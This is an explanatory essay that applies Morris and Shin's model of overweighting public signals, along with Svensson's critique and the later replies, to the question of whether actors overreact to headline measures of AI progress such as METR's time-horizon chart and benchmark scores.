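# The social value of public information and overreaction to headline measures of AI progress

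## Public signals, private signals and the wish to act as others do

The social value of public information is a topic in economics concerned with whether a group of people is better off when all of them receive the same piece of news. In artificial intelligence, the practical question is whether developers, governments and investors can overreact to a chart of AI progress when they all watch it and each cares what the others will do. An obvious candidate for such a chart is the one published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which plots the length of task that successive models can complete. ErnestScribbler (2026) notes in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that some observers call it "the most important chart in the world", and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated it in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

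In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin showed that people who want to act as others do will rationally give public news more weight than its accuracy warrants. In their account, public news both informs people about the world and gives them a common point to coordinate around. They had central banks and financial news in mind, and an earlier draft was titled "The CNBC Effect", after the American business channel.

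For AI, this news is mostly a handful of headline indicators, which are single, widely reported numbers or announcements that people take to show how fast AI is progressing. Some are benchmark scores. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into interactive puzzles without stating the rules or the goal, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own test software around it, according to Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. By December a successor had reached 100%, again with a special setup, according to Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. Other indicators are compute figures, such as an estimate that a new model took ten times as many arithmetic operations to train as the one before it. Others are official announcements, such as a government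 body's statement that it has tested a new model and found no serious danger. In the United States, the small federal division that assesses new AI products has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The basic terms

Guests at an outdoor wedding must each decide at home how warmly to dress, without knowing how cold the evening will be. Economists call an unknown fact that people want their actions to fit the *fundamental*, and write it θ (the Greek letter theta). For people who watch AI, the fundamental might be how fast AI progress is speeding up.

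The couple have sent the guests a weather forecast in one message that shows every guest's address. The forecast is a *public signal*, written y, which is evidence that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. One guest has also phoned a cousin who lives near the venue and expects a chill. The cousin's opinion is a *private signal*, written x, which is evidence that only one person has. The other guests have private signals too, from their own cousins or from looking at the sky.

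Signals contain errors, and *precision* measures how small those errors tend to be. It is one divided by the variance of the error, which is the average of the squared errors. If one garden thermometer typically misses by one degree and another by two, the second is a quarter as precise as the first. α is the precision of the public signal and β is the precision of each private one. A guest who cared only about keeping warm would weight the forecast and the cousin's opinion in proportion to their precisions.

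It matters that the addresses were showing because a fact that everybody knows is not necessarily *common knowledge*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. When somebody says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, knows that the others know that she knows, and so on without end. Morris and Shin's public signal is common knowledge in this full sense. If every AI company studied a chart in secret, each believing itself the only reader, the chart would be shared evidence but not a public signal.

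Beliefs about other people's beliefs are *higher-order beliefs*. The same encyclopedia describes a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's white silk gown, sees her glare, and says that it was his fault. Both of them already knew that, but he says it so that she will know that he knows. People reason about each other's knowledge in this way without noticing.

Actions are *strategic complements* if each person wants to do more when others do more, and *strategic substitutes* if each wants to do less. Few guests want to be the only one in a heavy coat, so the more lightly the others dress, the more lightly each wants to dress. At a potluck, the more salad the others bring, the less reason anyone has to make one. An AI company that speeds up because its rival has sped up is treating speed as a complement, while a company that drops a product because a rival already sells a good one is treating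 products as substitutes. Morris and Shin's main argument concerns complements. In their model, the *coordination motive*, r, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a person puts on matching others rather than matching the fundamental. A guest with an r of 0 dresses for the temperature, and a guest with an r close to 1 dresses almost entirely to match the other guests.

Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, consider an investor with two equally good pieces of evidence about what an asset will pay, one public and one private. The investor should weight them equally when predicting the payoff, but should give more weight to the public one when predicting what other investors expect on average, because the others have seen it too. Similarly, the wedding guest's cousin may be as reliable as the forecast, but the forecast is a better guide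 to what the other guests expect, because none of them has spoken to her cousin.

### Keynes's beauty contest

Keynes gave the best-known illustration of this reasoning in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), where he compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average choice. A competitor who wants to win therefore ignores his own taste and picks the faces he thinks the others will pick. But the others are doing the same, so he has to work out what average opinion expects average opinion to be, not just which faces most people find pretty. Keynes called this the third degree and believed that some people practise "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees".

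Keynes said that it is not foolish for investors to try to predict the market's opinion. An investor who believes that a share is worth 30 on its long-run prospects has no reason to pay 25 for it now if he expects the market to price it at 20 in three months and means to sell then. Experts who know better than the crowd will not necessarily correct it, because they earn their living by predicting price changes a little sooner than others. Professionals can play this game among themselves without anyone being fooled, as in Musical Chairs, where every player knows that the music will stop.

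Keynes granted that some investors ignore the crowd and buy on sound long-term estimates, and that it makes a great difference to a market whether they predominate. But he thought the odds were against them. Estimating what a business will earn over ten years is much harder than guessing the crowd's next move, and an investor who means to hold through the market's swings needs larger reserves and less borrowed money. Where committees or boards manage the funds, they also see the long-term investor as eccentric and rash. Keynes observed that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". This concern for reputation does not depend on resale prices, so it could weigh just as much on a minister or a research director who never trades a share.

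The newspaper competition is an extreme case, with a coordination motive (r) of 1, because it offers no reward for identifying the prettiest face. Most real decisions have a lower r, because a share eventually pays dividends or fails to, and an AI model eventually does the work or fails to. Keynes denied that guessing what the crowd will do always prevails over judging the asset, and he thought the habit of guessing was much stronger in New York than in London. The size of r therefore has to be found case by case. Morris and Shin combined both motives in one model, in which people want to be right and to act as others do, and asked how a public signal affects such people.

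### Three things that go by the name of overreaction

Morris and Shin say that people in their model "overreact" to public information, a word other economists use for quite different behaviour. In their sense, it begins with *overweighting*, which means giving a public signal more weight than its precision alone would justify. *Overreaction* is the larger shared movement in actions that follows. If the forecast is too warm, the guests all dress too lightly and get cold. When the public signal errs on the reassuring side, as it does here, this overreaction is called *complacency*. Morris and Shin stress that overreaction requires neither wishful thinking nor irrationality. Each guest's belief about the temperature is exactly what her evidence supports, but her choice of clothes leans towards the forecast because she correctly foresees what the others will wear. The outcome is an equilibrium,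 meaning that no guest could do better by changing her own choice while the rest kept theirs.

*Psychological overreaction* is a mistake about the facts, which a person can make without considering what anyone else will do. Keynes gives an example a few paragraphs before the beauty contest: shares in American ice companies were said to sell for more in summer, when profits were seasonally high, although every buyer knew that winter would come. *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) collects modern evidence. People who use their information well still make errors, but nobody could have predicted the direction of those errors from what was known at the time. Yet in a survey of finance chiefs at large American companies from 1998 to 2012, forecasts of earnings growth were systematically too high when recent profits had been good.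 Similarly, after stock analysts raise their long-term forecasts for S&P 500 companies, actual growth tends to fall short of those forecasts.

Whether people overreact to news depends on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people simple guessing tasks with two equally likely answers and one clue, and varied how often the clue was right. When the clue was right less than 60% of the time, people read too much into it, and they treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were. When it was right more than two-thirds of the time, they read too little into it. The switch came at about 64%. Prices in sports betting and stock options showed a similar pattern, moving too much when the outcome was still far off and too little or about the right amount near the end. If a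 single benchmark score is only weak evidence about where AI will be in several years, people would tend to make too much of it even without any wish to keep up with one another. They would tend to make too little of strong evidence about AI progress.

An *information cascade* arises when people act one after another and can see what their predecessors did but not what they knew. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three people who must each adopt or reject something new. Each has a private clue that is more likely right than wrong. Ann goes first and follows her clue. Bob can infer Ann's clue from her choice. If his own clue agrees with it, he does as she did, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose that both adopt. Carol now knows that Ann's clue was favourable and that Bob's probably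 was, which is enough to outweigh an unfavourable clue of her own, so she adopts whatever her clue is. Nobody after her can learn anything from her choice, so the next person is in the same position and also adopts. Everyone who follows does the same, even though all their choices may rest on only Ann's clue and Bob's coin toss.

Carol wants only to be right and does not care whether she matches anybody. The wedding guests want to match, and they choose their clothes before seeing what anyone else is wearing. Morris and Shin write that cascades and the overweighting of public news both waste private evidence that would have been useful to the group, but that "the mechanisms are very different". A cascade is fragile because everyone in it knows how little evidence it rests on, so a modest piece of fresh public news can break it. When people overweight public news, that news is the source of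 their shared error, so another noisy bulletin may not help.

Actual behaviour can mix all of these. Suppose an AI company raises its spending in the week after a record benchmark score. Its managers may not want to fall behind rivals they expect to respond to the score. They may have read too much into the score themselves. Or they may have watched two competitors raise their budgets and concluded that the competitors knew something. An outside observer sees only the larger budget and cannot tell which of these reasons led to it.

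## Why rational actors overweight a public signal

### The 2002 model

The population in Morris and Shin's model is a continuum of actors, which means a crowd so large that no single person's choice moves the average. Each actor chooses a number, a. For a wedding guest this could be the temperature she dresses for, and for an AI company the rate at which it expands its spending. An actor's payoff is

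u = −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(L − L̄)

The first term is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between an actor's choice and the fundamental, θ. In the second term, L is the average squared distance between this actor's choice and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L across the population. An actor therefore gains by matching the others more closely than the average actor does. This matching term is zero-sum across the population, so if everyone's choices become more alike, L and L̄ fall together and the group gains nothing from this term.

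To find the best choice, consider a small change in a. It changes the penalty for missing θ in proportion to (1 − r)(a − θ), and the penalty for standing apart in proportion to r(a − ā), where ā is the average action. L̄ stays where it is, because one person in a huge crowd cannot shift it. At the best choice the two effects sum to zero. The actor knows neither θ nor ā, so she uses her expectations of them, written E:

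a = (1 − r)E(θ) + rE(ā)

With r = 3/4, a guest who expects 15 degrees and thinks that the others will dress for 19 on average dresses for 18.

Actors can follow such a rule without wanting to resemble one another. Morris and Shin note that it also describes prices in an older economic model, in which sellers live on separate islands. Sellers supply more when they think their own price is high compared with the average price elsewhere, while buyers' demand depends on how much money they think is in circulation. The price that balances supply and demand on each island is a weighted average of the expected money supply and the expected average price. If sellers respond to prices three times as strongly as buyers do, r, the weight on the expected average price, is 3/4.

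Actors overweight the public signal only when they also have private signals. If everybody knew θ, everybody would choose it, whatever the value of r. If the public signal y were the only evidence, everybody would choose y, as would a person who cared only about accuracy.

### How much weight the public signal gets

In the full model the public signal y equals θ plus an error that everyone shares, and each private signal x equals θ plus an error of its own. The errors are independent and follow bell curves, and the actors have no other evidence about θ. An actor's best estimate of the fundamental is then

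E(θ) = (αy + βx) / (α + β)

so the weight on the public signal that accuracy alone would justify is α/(α + β).

Now suppose that all the other actors put some weight w on the public signal and the rest, 1 − w, on their own private signals. In a large crowd the private errors cancel out, so the average action is wy + (1 − w)θ. An actor who puts her estimate of this average into her best reply arrives at

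a = rwy + (1 − rw)E(θ)

Her estimate of θ already includes the public signal at its proper weight. The term rwy adds the public signal a second time, because it helps her to predict what the others will do. In equilibrium her total weight on the public signal must equal the w that she assumed for the others, and solving for it gives

w = α / (α + β(1 − r))

If the forecast and the cousins are equally precise (α = β = 1) and r is 3/4, each guest gives the forecast a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the forecast is 20 degrees and one guest's cousin predicts 10, the guest's best estimate is 15. She expects the other guests to dress for 19 on average, so she dresses for 18.

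The weight rises to 0.8 because each person responds to the weight the others use. If the others used the accuracy-only weight of 0.5, her best reply would be about 0.69. If they all reasoned the same way and used 0.69, her best reply would be 0.76. Another round would give 0.78, and further rounds would approach 0.8. Real people may stop after a step or two, which would leave their weight between 0.5 and 0.8.

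| Coordination motive (r) | Weight on public signal when both signals are equally precise (α = β = 1) | Weight when the private signal is four times as precise (α = 1/4, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1/4 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3/4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 9/10 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The right-hand column could describe an AI company whose own tests measure the pace of progress with four times the precision of a famous benchmark. If the company cared only about accuracy, it would give the benchmark a fifth of the weight. With an r of 3/4 it gives the benchmark half the weight, and with an r of 9/10 it gives the benchmark more than twice as much weight as its own tests.

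Huo and Pedroni (2020) proved in *A Single-Judge Solution to Beauty Contests* that each actor behaves like a lone judge who only wants to estimate the fundamental but treats private evidence as less precise than it is. In Morris and Shin's model, the judge multiplies the private precision, β, by 1 − r. When r is 3/4, the judge treats a private signal as a quarter as precise as it is, which is the same as doubling its typical error. The equivalence also holds when signals arrive over time and when people care about some neighbours more than others, provided that the errors follow bell curves and the best replies are weighted sums.

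Overweighting the public signal makes people's actions more alike but their average noisier. Suppose each signal typically misses by one degree. If guests weighted the signals only by accuracy, they would typically differ from the average guest by half a degree, and the average guest would typically be half a degree off the true temperature. With the equilibrium weight of 0.8 on the forecast, the typical difference between guests shrinks to 0.2 degrees, but the average guest's typical error grows to 0.8. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, showed that the same tradeoff holds for a much wider class of payoffs: a stronger coordination motive reduces the spread of actions and increases the swings in their average caused by noise. An observer who saw guests in similar clothes might take this as strong evidence about the weather, even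 though much of the agreement came from one forecast.

### Other kinds of signals

The overweighting does not depend on the normal distributions that the formula assumes. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"*, work through a case with two actors, where θ is either 0 or 1 and each signal points to one or the other. Suppose that the public signal is right 60% of the time, each private signal is right 90% of the time, and the public signal points to 1. Actors who cared only about accuracy would choose 0.93 if their private signal agreed and 0.14 if it disagreed. With an r of 3/4, their formulas give 0.76 and 0.38. As r approaches 1, both choices approach 0.6, so the actors almost ignore their private signals even though these are much more accurate than the public one.

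When r is exactly 1, people care only about matching each other, so any action that everyone takes is an equilibrium, whether or not it follows the public signal. For r below 1, Morris and Shin argued that their equilibrium is the only one. Angeletos and Pavan found a gap in that proof and closed it by assuming that actions cannot be arbitrarily large.

Private signals are also rarely as independent as the basic model assumes. If all the cousins live in the same cold valley, they will tend to be wrong together. Morris and Shin found that when two actors' private errors have a correlation ρ, each actor weights a private signal as if its precision were (1 − r)/(1 − rρ) of the true value. With r at 3/4, an independent signal counts at a quarter of its precision. A signal with a correlation of 0.8 counts at five-eighths, and the discount disappears as the correlation approaches 1. An actor who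 wants to match others will therefore favour evidence whose errors the others are likely to share. The same would apply to two AI companies whose confidential tests had the same flaw.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Morris and Shin derived the equilibrium a second time from higher-order beliefs, which shows where the extra weight comes from. Since the average action itself depends on such beliefs, replacing ā in the best reply again and again turns a guest's choice into an endless sum:

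a = (1 − r)[E(θ) + rE(Ē(θ)) + r²E(Ē(Ē(θ))) + …]

Here Ē is the average expectation across all actors. Each further layer of belief has less weight in her decision, because r is less than 1.

The accuracy-only weight on a private signal is μ = β/(α + β), so her estimate of θ gives her own signal a weight of μ. To estimate the others' average expectation of θ, she reasons that they also give their private signals a weight of μ. She has not seen those signals, so her best guess at their average is her own estimate of θ, in which her signal has a weight of μ. Her signal therefore has a weight of μ² in her second-order belief and μ³ in her third-order belief. Since μ is less than 1, this weight shrinks towards zero at higher orders, and the weight on the public signal approaches 1.

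For the guest with a forecast of 20 degrees and a cousin who predicts 10, μ is 1/2:

| What she estimates | Weight on her cousin | Her estimate (degrees) | Share in her decision when r = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature | 1/2 | 15 | 0.25 |
| What guests expect on average | 1/4 | 17.5 | 0.19 |
| What guests on average expect guests to expect | 1/8 | 18.75 | 0.14 |
| One layer further | 1/16 | 19.4 | 0.11 |
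| The limit | 0 | 20 | – |

The sum of all the layers, each multiplied by its share, is 18 degrees, the same answer as before. In general, the weights on her private signal sum to (1 − r)μ/(1 − rμ), which equals β(1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)). The public signal gets the remaining weight, α/(α + β(1 − r)).

The argument depends on the fact that the *law of iterated expectations* holds for one person but not for the average across a group. A person's best guess today of what she will expect tomorrow is whatever she expects today, because if she foresaw being more hopeful tomorrow, she would already be more hopeful now. But people's average guess about the average expectation need not equal the average expectation.

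The law of iterated expectations does not hold for average expectations. Suppose that the forecast is 20 degrees and that every cousin says 10. Each guest expects 15, so the average expectation is 15. But each guest also thinks that her own cousin's figure was too low, and that the other cousins, whom she has not heard, said about 15 on average. She therefore expects the other guests to settle halfway between 15 and the forecast, so every guest puts the average expectation at 17.5. It is reasonable for her to move her own estimate towards the forecast, and to assume that the others start from her corrected figure and move further. Morris and Shin showed that if the law did hold for averages, every layer of expectations would reduce to the first, and everyone would act on her own best estimate of θ.

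Allen and colleagues describe the layers as a random walk between two places, the truth and the public signal. At each step, a walker at the truth stays there with probability μ and otherwise moves to the public signal and remains there. The chance of still being at the truth after k steps is therefore μ^k. They note that the layers eventually reach what public information alone would suggest even without normal distributions, as long as everybody started with the same beliefs before seeing any signals. The approach may not be steady, however, because with some kinds of signals a layer can move the other way.

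"Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets" explains how an asset's price can lean towards public news even if no trader wishes to conform. If traders buy to resell soon, as Keynes's investors do, today's price is an average expectation of tomorrow's average expectation, and so on until the asset pays out. In the paper's simplest example, with equally precise signals and three rounds to go, the true value has a weight of 1/8 in the price and the public signal has 7/8. In its fuller model, where traders also learn from past prices, prices still respond more slowly to the asset's true value than the traders' own opinions do.

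Both models assume that the actors would agree if they had the same evidence, and that each wants equally to match everyone else. Golub and Morris (2020), in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, relaxed both assumptions for people whose wish to match is so strong that they end up choosing nearly the same action. If people hold the same initial beliefs, they settle on what they all expected before any private signals arrived, regardless of who wants to match whom. If their initial beliefs differ, the outcome depends on who wants to match whom. When they all have the same information, the common action is an average of their initial expectations, with most weight on the actors whom many others want to match, directly or through intermediaries. Golub and Morris also describe a "tyranny of the least-informed", in which the group can settle close to the initial opinion of the person whose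 private evidence is least precise, even when everyone's evidence is precise. This can happen if that person's evidence is sufficiently worse than the rest. She leans most on her initial opinion, and the others adjust to her because they want to match.

### When actors want to differ

If actions are strategic substitutes, people underweight the public signal because they want to act differently from others, who also see that signal. Angeletos and Pavan's version of the formula allows r to be negative. With equally precise signals and an r of −3/4, the weight on the public signal falls to 0.36, below the 0.5 that would give the most accurate estimate. Actions then vary more across people, and errors in the public signal move the average action less.

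Morris and Shin cite an early example by the economist Roy Radner, in which two members of a team share a loss that is larger when both err in the same direction. They might, for instance, each order half the wine for a party. If one orders too much and the other too little, the errors offset each other, but if both trust the same wrong guest list, the errors add up. The team does best when each member relies more on private evidence than a person working alone would.

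Professional economic forecasters may underweight public signals to stand out, since being right when everyone else is wrong is good for business. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, tested whether public news predicted forecasters' errors in a quarterly survey of about 40 forecasters run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Their main public signal was the previous survey's average forecast. The forecasters gave that signal too little weight and the rest of their information too much. They also underweighted new economic data, but by less. This fits a wish to stand out, because the previous average is a more direct guide to what rivals will say. The errors in the forecasters' private information largely cancelled out in the average forecast, and Gemmi and Valchev estimate that this made the average 30 to 100% more precise than it would have been if everyone had reported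 honestly.

The survey is anonymous, but Gemmi and Valchev say the forecasters submit the same numbers that they publish elsewhere under their own names, so they could still have a reason to show off. They also found no such bias in the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay confidential for five years. Adam, Kuang and Xie, in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, instead attribute the pattern in the same survey to forecasters who think too highly of their own information. The comparison with the Federal Reserve favours the strategic explanation but does not settle the matter, since its staff might be less overconfident. Either way, whether a public signal dominates when people watch each other depends on the sign of r as much as its size.

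### The same behaviour can be good or bad for a group

The argument so far does not show that overweighting does any harm. The equilibrium weight depends only on the parts of the payoff that an actor can influence, while the group's welfare also depends on other parts. Morris and Shin's web appendix shows this with a more general payoff, which adds one term for how spread out everyone's actions are and another for how far the average action is from the fundamental. In a large population, neither term changes anyone's choice, because no individual can affect it, but both can change whether the outcome is good.

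If mismatched clothes spoiled the wedding photographs for everybody, one guest among hundreds could not fix this, so she would still give the forecast a weight of 0.8, but the group would now benefit from the resulting similarity. If instead the venue set its heating by how warmly the guests were dressed on average, a shared mistake would leave everyone colder. Each guest would again give the forecast a weight of 0.8, but the overweighting would harm the group more than in the original example. An observer who saw only the guests' clothes could not tell the two weddings apart. Angeletos and Pavan therefore warn against treating strong reactions to public news as undesirable in themselves. In the original 2002 model, the matching term is zero-sum, so the group gains nothing from similarity and its welfare depends only on how close people's actions are to θ.

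## When a more accurate public signal does harm, and why critics call this rare

Morris and Shin measure the group's welfare as the average squared distance between actions and θ, with a minus sign so that a higher number is better. An actor who gives the public signal a weight of w misses θ by w times the public error plus 1 − w times her own private error. The two errors are independent, so her expected squared miss is w²/α + (1 − w)²/β. Substituting the equilibrium weight, α/(α + β(1 − r)), gives the expected welfare of the group:

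W = −[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

Suppose that r is 3/4 and that each guest's cousin typically misses the temperature by one degree (β = 1). Without a forecast, the guests dress by what their cousins say, and the average squared miss is 1. The couple then send a poor forecast, which typically misses by 2.8 degrees (α = 1/8). Its accuracy justifies a weight of 1/9, but the guests give it 1/3. Because they now rely less on their cousins, the cousins' errors contribute only 0.44 to the average squared miss, but the forecast's error adds 0.89. The total rises to 1.33, so the guests dress worse than they would have without the forecast.

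Improving a poor forecast slightly can also make things worse. Differentiating the formula shows how welfare responds to a small gain in the precision of the public signal:

dW/dα = [α − (2r − 1)(1 − r)β] / [α + β(1 − r)]³

The denominator is always positive, so the gain does harm when

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

A more precise forecast has smaller errors, but the guests also give it more weight. If they care enough about matching and the forecast is poor enough, the extra weight does more harm than the smaller errors prevent. More precise private signals always raise welfare in this model. Morris and Shin's rule of thumb is that when people are already very well informed, officials should publish more information only if it is very precise.

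### Svensson's objection

Some readers took this as an argument for official secrecy. In 2004 *The Economist* covered the idea under the headline "It's not always good to talk". Svensson (2006), in *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, argued that these readers had drawn the wrong lesson. Svensson kept the original model and asked how often the condition for harm would hold, while other critics changed the model, for instance by counting a benefit to the group from acting alike.

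If r is 1/2 or less, (2r − 1)(1 − r) is zero or negative, and a ratio of precisions cannot be below zero. A small gain in precision can therefore do harm only if people care more about matching each other than about being right. The expression peaks at 1/8 when r = 3/4 and falls to zero as r approaches 1/2 or 1. So for a small gain to do harm, the public signal must be less than an eighth as precise as each private one, which means that its errors have more than eight times the variance. At any other r, it must be even less precise. When r is 5/8 or 7/8, for example, the variance of its errors must be more than 10⅔ times as large.

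The harmful range shrinks at high values of r because people already give even a poor public signal most of the weight. Making it more precise adds little to that weight and mainly reduces the errors everyone shares.

The factor of eight applies to squared errors, so it is less extreme than it sounds. When r is 3/4 and cousins usually miss by one degree, a forecast that usually misses by three is bad enough for a small gain in its accuracy to do harm.

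Morris and Shin's own web appendix contains a similarly tight restriction. In their version with only two possible states of the world, a more accurate public signal can do harm only if each private signal is right at least 97% of the time.

### Whether to release a signal at all

Svensson's second test compares having a public signal with having none. Without one, everybody follows a private signal and welfare is −1/β. Setting the welfare formula equal to −1/β and solving for α gives the hurdle precision:

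ᾱ = β(2r − 1)

A public signal with a precision above ᾱ is better than none. Since r is less than 1, ᾱ is always below β, the precision of each private signal, so a public signal at least that precise is always better than none.

The hurdle means that a public signal is worse than none exactly when people give it more than twice the weight that its accuracy justifies. The expected squared miss is a quadratic function of the weight on the public signal, and it is lowest at the accuracy-only weight, α/(α + β). People who give the signal zero weight are as well off as they would be without it. A quadratic curve is symmetric around its lowest point, so people are equally well off at twice the accuracy-only weight and worse off at any higher weight.

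Whether overweighting does harm is a separate question. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, calculated welfare for people who give each signal the weight that is best for the group, which in this model is its accuracy-only weight. Welfare is then −1/(α + β), so making either signal more precise would always help these people. The table compares the two cases for r = 3/4 and β = 1.

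| Precision of public signal (α) | Equilibrium weight | Accuracy-only weight | Equilibrium welfare | Welfare under accuracy-only weights | Cost of overweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −1.33 | −0.89 | 0.44 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −1.25 | −0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −1.00 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.68 | −0.50 | 0.18 |
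| 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 | −0.22 | −0.20 | 0.02 |

Overweighting lowers welfare in every row that has a signal. But when α is 1, having the signal still raises welfare from −1 to −0.68, so the couple should send the forecast even though the guests will overreact to it. One can therefore consistently accept both Morris and Shin's account of how people behave and Svensson's case for publishing.

When r is 3/4, the two tests lead to different advice for α between 1/8 and 1/2. The AI companies in the earlier example, whose own tests were four times as precise as a famous benchmark, are in this range. Their welfare is −1.25 with the benchmark and −1 without it, so they would be better off if it didn't exist. But as long as it does, they gain from every improvement in its precision.

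Morris and Shin had noticed this all-or-nothing pattern. If an official body can freely choose any precision up to some ceiling, its best choice is either to publish nothing or to publish the most precise signal it can. Svensson replied that having no public information isn't an option, because some always exists. A new signal can therefore help at a lower precision than it would need on its own. When public signals have independent errors, their precisions add up. Suppose the guests already share an old almanac with a precision of 1/16, which puts welfare at −1.28. A new forecast then leaves them better off if it raises total public precision above about 0.22, whereas without the almanac the forecast would need a precision of 0.5. If the almanac's precision is 1/8 or more, any independent forecast helps, however imprecise. Similarly, AI companies and governments already see many published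 scores and estimates, so the value of one more score depends on what it adds to them.

A publisher who does not know how good people's private evidence is might want to guard against the worst case, which in the basic model is that people have none. Welfare is then −1/α, where α is the precision of the public signal, so a more precise signal always raises welfare. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about the worst case when private evidence is costly. This favours publishing if the publisher is mainly worried about failing to inform people who have no other evidence. It is less relevant if the publisher knows that the audience is well informed.

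### Are public bodies better informed?

Svensson also thought it extremely unlikely in practice that a central bank's information would be more than eight times as noisy as one firm's, because central banks spend far more than any private firm on collecting and analysing economic data. He considered it conservative to assume that the two were equally precise. He expected the bank's advantage to be even larger for news about its own intentions.

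His evidence came from *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000), which compared forecasts by the staff of the US Federal Reserve with commercial ones. The staff forecasts were still confidential, so commercial forecasters could not have copied them. In the working-paper version (1996), Romer and Romer found that the gap between the two forecasts predicted the commercial forecaster's error very well. On average, actual inflation differed from the commercial forecast by roughly the whole gap, so anyone who had seen both forecasts would have done best to ignore the commercial one.

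This advantage did not last. D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, extended the comparison to 2001 and found that from 1992 the Federal Reserve was ahead only on inflation, and only over a very short horizon. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 staff forecasts made between 1980 and 2019 with the consensus of a commercial survey. The average squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for the survey, and the survey had generally been more accurate since the early 2000s.

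Part of the original advantage may also have come from inside knowledge rather than better analysis. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates, and its staff forecast inflation using an assumed path for them, which outsiders have to guess. Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2022), in *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage*, estimated that monetary policy explains 20 to 30% of the difference in average squared error between the staff's forecasts and outsiders' forecasts. In periods when financial markets expected the path the staff had assumed, the staff seemed to have no advantage.

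None of this overturns Svensson's conclusion, because equal precision passes both of his tests at any r. The comparisons also overstate the precision of private information. The consensus averages about 50 forecasters, who all use public statistics as well as their own evidence, so one firm's private evidence is probably much less precise. But the Federal Reserve's staff read the same statistics, so comparing forecasts does not measure α and β cleanly.

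The argument is harder to apply to AI. An organisation that publishes a benchmark does not set the pace of AI progress, so it lacks the inside knowledge that a central bank has. A company that can test its own unreleased models may know more about that pace than the benchmark's publisher. But each company sees only its own models, while a public chart can compare many.

### The reply by Morris, Shin and Tong

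In their *Reply*, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) wrote that they "accept the conclusions in Svensson (2006)." They added that the hurdle precision can still be high, because β(2r − 1) approaches β as r approaches 1. Whether a particular public signal is precise enough to justify its release is therefore an empirical question.

A high r narrows the range in which a small gain in precision does harm, but it also raises the precision a public signal needs to be better than none, and it makes the worst outcome much worse. For r above 1/2, the lowest possible welfare with a public signal is −1/(4r(1 − r)β), which falls without limit as r approaches 1. The table gives examples for β = 1, where welfare without a public signal is −1.

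| Coordination motive (r) | A small gain in precision does harm if α is below | Hurdle precision | Lowest possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −1.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.50 | −1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.80 | −2.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | −25.3 |

In the last row, the worst public signal typically misses by about 10 degrees, and people give it half the weight, so they typically miss by about 5 degrees. With their private signals alone, they would typically have missed by 1 degree. A signal this poor may be unusual, but "rare" in this debate means that few combinations of α, β and r produce harm, not that the harm is small.

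James and Lawler read the reply as a concession, but they found that publishing does harm at every value of r if the central bank can also act directly on its information.

### When the signals share an error

Morris, Shin and Tong also argued that if a flawed conventional wisdom has taken hold, people's private signals will share its error, and the public signal may too. In their example, the more precise of two public signals leaves people worse off.

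In terms of the wedding, suppose that there are two guests and that each guest's cousin has read the same folk prediction about the summer. Half of the folk prediction's error, z, enters each cousin's estimate, along with half of an error of the cousin's own:

x = θ + ½z + ½ε

All the basic errors in the example have a variance of 1, so each cousin's estimate has a variance of 1/2. The couple can consult a weather station, which has an independent error, and a local newspaper, whose only error is ω times z. The higher ω is, the more the newspaper depends on the folk prediction. The couple can either combine the two sources into their best estimate of the temperature or pass on the station's reading alone.

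If ω is 1, the two sources are equally precise and the best estimate is their average, which is twice as precise as the station alone. But when r is 1/2, the guests' average squared miss is larger with the combined estimate (0.39) than with the station's reading (0.35). If the errors were independent, greater precision could not do harm at an r of 1/2. It does harm here because the newspaper largely repeats a mistake the guests have already heard from their cousins.

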